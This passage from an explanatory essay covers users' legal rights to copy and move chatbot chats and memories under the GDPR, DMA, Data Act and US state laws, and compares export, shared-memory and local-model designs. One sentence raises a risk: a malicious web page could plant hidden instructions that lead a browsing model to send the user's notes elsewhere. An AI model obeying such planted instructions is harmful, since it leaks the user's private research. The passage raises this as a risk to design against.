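The import tool was also unavailable at first in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where people have some of the strongest legal rights to move their data. Google has since extended it to the UK (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

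Memory import is less reliable. Gemini and Claude both give the user a prompt that instructs the old chatbot to write out everything it remembers. The user pastes the prompt into the old chatbot, then pastes the answer into the new service. Anthropic's prompt tells the old chatbot not to summarise or omit anything and to confirm that the list is complete. The user can't check that confirmation, because the old chatbot is the only source for both it and the list. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

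### Rights to a copy and to a transfer

If the student lives in the European Union, the GDPR gives them two rights. The first is the right of access in Article 15, which requires the provider to supply a copy of the student's personal data, including anything it has inferred about them, normally free and within a month. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a credit agency had sent a man only a summary of his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data.

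Article 20 gives the student a right to data portability. The company must provide the data in a format that software can read and, where technically feasible, send it directly to another company. But the right covers only personal data that the student "provided", and only if the company processes it on the basis of consent or a contract.

The student provided the prompts, but lawyers could dispute whether the replies count as "provided" too. In 2017, Europe's data protection regulators advised that the term includes what a company observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers or creates, such as "algorithmic results". A provider could say that the fungi paragraph is an algorithmic result. The student could answer that the regulators had in mind things like credit scores, which a company works out about someone, while the chatbot wrote this paragraph at the student's request.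 The provider's reading fits the wording better, but the student's better serves the purpose of Article 20, since half a conversation is little use to another service. Memory entries are easier to classify. The provider's system writes most of them, so Article 20 probably doesn't cover them, though Article 15 does.

Article 15 also has a gap, because it covers information about the student, and the paragraph is about fungi. In *YS* (2014), the court held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data. It took a broader view of exam answers in *Nowak*, which supports a claim to the student's messages but less clearly to the model's. The large providers currently include both sides of the conversation in their exports, so this question would matter mainly if one of them stopped.

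The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets stricter rules for the largest platforms. The European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on how it fits with the GDPR. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the DMA covers data that people provide or generate through their activity, and requires free, continuous, real-time portability. "Generate" describes a chatbot's replies better than "provided", though the DMA also excludes inferred data. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that the DMA's right, unlike the GDPR's, extends to personal data about other people. The labmate's details could therefore move with the chat.

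This would suit the student well if it applied to chatbots. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed 23 services under the DMA, including Google Search and WhatsApp but no stand-alone chatbot. The Commission decided not to change the law, but according to its *DMA Review*, it will assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already contains. The law already covers AI features that are an integral part of a listed service, so a student who asked about seedlings inside Google Search might have a stronger right than one who used the Gemini app. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, but that law mainly concerns illegal content and other risks to the public, and doesn't give users this right.

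The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could help in two ways. It gives people access to data from connected devices, so the laboratory could claim the readings from a connected moisture sensor in its greenhouse. It also helps customers switch between cloud services, and defines the data they can export as inputs and outputs, including those "cogenerated" by the customer's use of the service, except for the provider's trade secrets. That definition roughly describes a chat, but it is unclear whether a consumer chatbot counts as the kind of computing service the act covers. A university that rents a whole AI platform would have a better case than the student.

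In the United States, users' right to a copy of their data depends on the state. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most include a right to a portable copy. Virginia's covers data the consumer "provided", which raises the same argument as in Europe, while Connecticut's covers data the company processes. Since July 2026, Connecticut has also let people see inferences about them, and California's attorney general interpreted California's law similarly in 2022. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, requires social media companies to let users move their data through open technical standards. A similar law for chatbots could let users transfer their data continuously instead of downloading it once.

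### Local-first software

Even under a better law, the student would need somewhere to keep the record. *Local-First Software* (2019), by Martin Kleppmann and colleagues, proposed that the main copy of people's work should be on their own devices, with servers holding only secondary copies. It set out seven ideals: software should respond without waiting for a server, work on several devices, work offline, let people collaborate, keep data usable after the software's maker has gone, protect privacy by default and leave users in control. The paper used "ownership" to mean this control rather than copyright. That definition suits a session record, since the model's paragraph about fungi may have no copyright owner.

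But Kleppmann and colleagues had in mind work such as documents and drawings. A text editor on the student's laptop can work without a server, but a hosted chatbot has to send every message to the provider to get an answer. The first two designs below therefore put the record on the student's side and leave the model with the provider.

### Automatic export to the user's own storage

Google's scheduled export already provides most of the simplest design:

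1. The student links a storage account, such as Dropbox, and chooses how often to export.
2. Google regularly builds an archive of the chats, puts it in the student's folder and emails a link.
3. A backup program on the student's laptop copies each archive to an encrypted drive and keeps the older ones.
4. The student occasionally opens an archive to check it, and timestamps any that contain something important.

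Keeping the older archives is important because a chat that the student deletes by mistake in June will be missing from July's archive. With exports every 30 days, the student would lose about 15 days of work on average in an accident on a random day, whereas Marcel Bucher lost two years. The student would still lose any chat that both began and disappeared between two exports.

This takes perhaps an hour to set up, and the student keeps using the same model. It also creates another copy that someone could steal. Google warns that the storage company's own terms apply once the archive arrives, and that sharing the folder would expose the chats. Unless an employer controls the storage, it would have good reason to forbid this design for work accounts, because every export would send company material to a private folder. Each export would also copy the labmate's measurements.

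Users of ChatGPT and Claude have to request each export themselves. OpenAI's terms forbid extracting data automatically, so a student who wrote a program to request the exports could violate them. Providers could easily remove this obstacle by letting users schedule exports, as Google does.

### A memory store that several models can read

Under the second design, the student keeps the memory and lets different models consult it. Zhu and colleagues' open-source agent works roughly like this, with plain text files that the user and the agent both read and edit. For the student, the steps might be:

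1. The student creates a folder of notes on the laptop, with one note for the greenhouse results, another for rejected explanations, and so on.
2. When the student asks a question, a program searches the folder and sends only the relevant notes to the model.
3. The model answers and proposes a new note, which the student accepts, corrects or rejects.
4. The program saves the note with the date and a link to the original messages.
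5. The next week, the student connects another company's model to the same folder and carries on.

This works better than the memory-import tools because the student can read every note and doesn't have to rely on a chatbot's account of what it remembers. The third step also avoids a weakness of ChatGPT's memory entries, most of which users never asked for.

But the program has to find the right notes. A keyword search could miss a note about "mycorrhiza" (a partnership between fungi and roots) when the student asks about soil fungi. A search by meaning would probably find it but is worse at exact matches, so Zhu and colleagues describe combining the two, which makes the system more complex. They also warn that errors in a summarised history go unnoticed, build on one another and can't be repaired once the original is gone. A note such as "seed size ruled out" is a poor substitute for the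 messages that explain why, so the student should keep the full transcript as well.

Providers still receive the hypothesis under this design, because any note a model reads goes to the company that runs the model. A student who uses three models may have disclosed the hypothesis to three companies. If the program also lets the model browse the web, a malicious page could contain hidden instructions to send the notes elsewhere. It would be sensible to keep the labmate's measurements in a separate folder that no model can open without the labmate's agreement, and an employer could do the same with confidential files.

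Some companies offer to transfer memories between chatbots for users. MemoryPlugin, for instance, copies a user's ChatGPT memories into its own service, where Claude, Gemini and other chatbots can use them. Its help page describes the import as "a copy, not a move", because the originals stay in ChatGPT. The student can then continue with another chatbot, but depends on a different company to hold the memory.

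### A model on the user's own computer

The third design removes the provider from the session. It uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download:

1. The student downloads a model small enough for the laptop, and a program to run it.
2. The program loads the parameters into the computer's memory, and the student disconnects from the internet.
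3. The student has the conversation. The program saves every message to the laptop, along with any reasoning the model writes out before its answer.
4. The student backs up the transcript, the model file and the settings to an encrypted drive.

This design could meet all six requirements. It is the only one of the three that gives the student the model's written reasoning, and no company can withdraw the model later. The student could rerun the session years afterwards with the same model and settings and get a very similar, if not identical, result.

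The main drawback is reduced capability. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can handle. One with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, which needs specialised hardware. The student's local model would therefore usually be much smaller than the provider's, and it might never suggest fungi. As a compromise, the student could ask a hosted model the general question about drought, which reveals very little, then use the local model to test the suggestions against the greenhouse results.

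Christakis asked five chatbots how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak from a chat to other users. According to IAPP, all five first rated the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions, including moving sensitive work to offline models. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what its provider does with data, but the advice is sound for a hypothesis that someone would pay for.

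The student also takes over the provider's job of backing up and securing the chats. If the drive fails or a thief takes an unencrypted laptop, no company can restore the chats or lock the thief out. An employer may like that nothing goes to an outside company but dislike having the only record on one employee's machine. The labmate has a similar worry, since the student could delete the evidence of who contributed what.

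### The provider's remaining copy

When a student downloads a chat, the provider still has the original. Google says that downloading Gemini chats doesn't delete them from its servers. A copy lets the student answer the examiner and keep the record if the account is lost, but it doesn't prevent training, human review or a court order against the provider. Under European law, moving data to another provider under Article 20 doesn't oblige the old one to erase it either.

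The objection is right about the first two designs, and the third avoids it only by giving up the provider's model. For anyone who wants to keep using a hosted chatbot, custody needs an additional rule about the provider's copy. A workable version might have these parts:

- The provider keeps its copy only for purposes it has named, with a time limit for each.
- Training and other reuse need the user's separate permission, and refusing doesn't shorten or remove the user's own history.
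- When the user deletes a chat, the provider also deletes the memory entries and profiles it derived from that chat.
- Any service that imports the record asks again before training on it.
- An outside auditor checks that the provider does all this.

The rule would need exceptions for detecting misuse, complying with legal orders and resolving disputes, such as one over the labmate's contribution. These exceptions should let the provider keep a chat longer, but not train on it.

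Without the auditor, the rule would add little to what users have now. IAPP calls present protections "overwhelmingly promise-based", meaning users must trust policies and settings that the provider can change. Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode would allow staff access only case by case, with logs that nobody can alter and regular independent reviews. Oversight could range from a company's own declaration, which on its own would still require users to trust the company, to certification or a regulator's formal seal.

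Technology could enforce part of the rule. A chatbot provider could answer requests on servers it can't read, as Apple says it does, and store the history encrypted with a key that only the student holds. Its staff then couldn't read the stored copy, and the provider couldn't train on it. This would protect only requests that stay within the provider's system. Axios points out that Apple's protection doesn't apply when a user chooses to send a request on to ChatGPT. The provider would also find it harder to spot fraud that spreads over many chats, and it couldn't recover the forty messages if the student lost the key.
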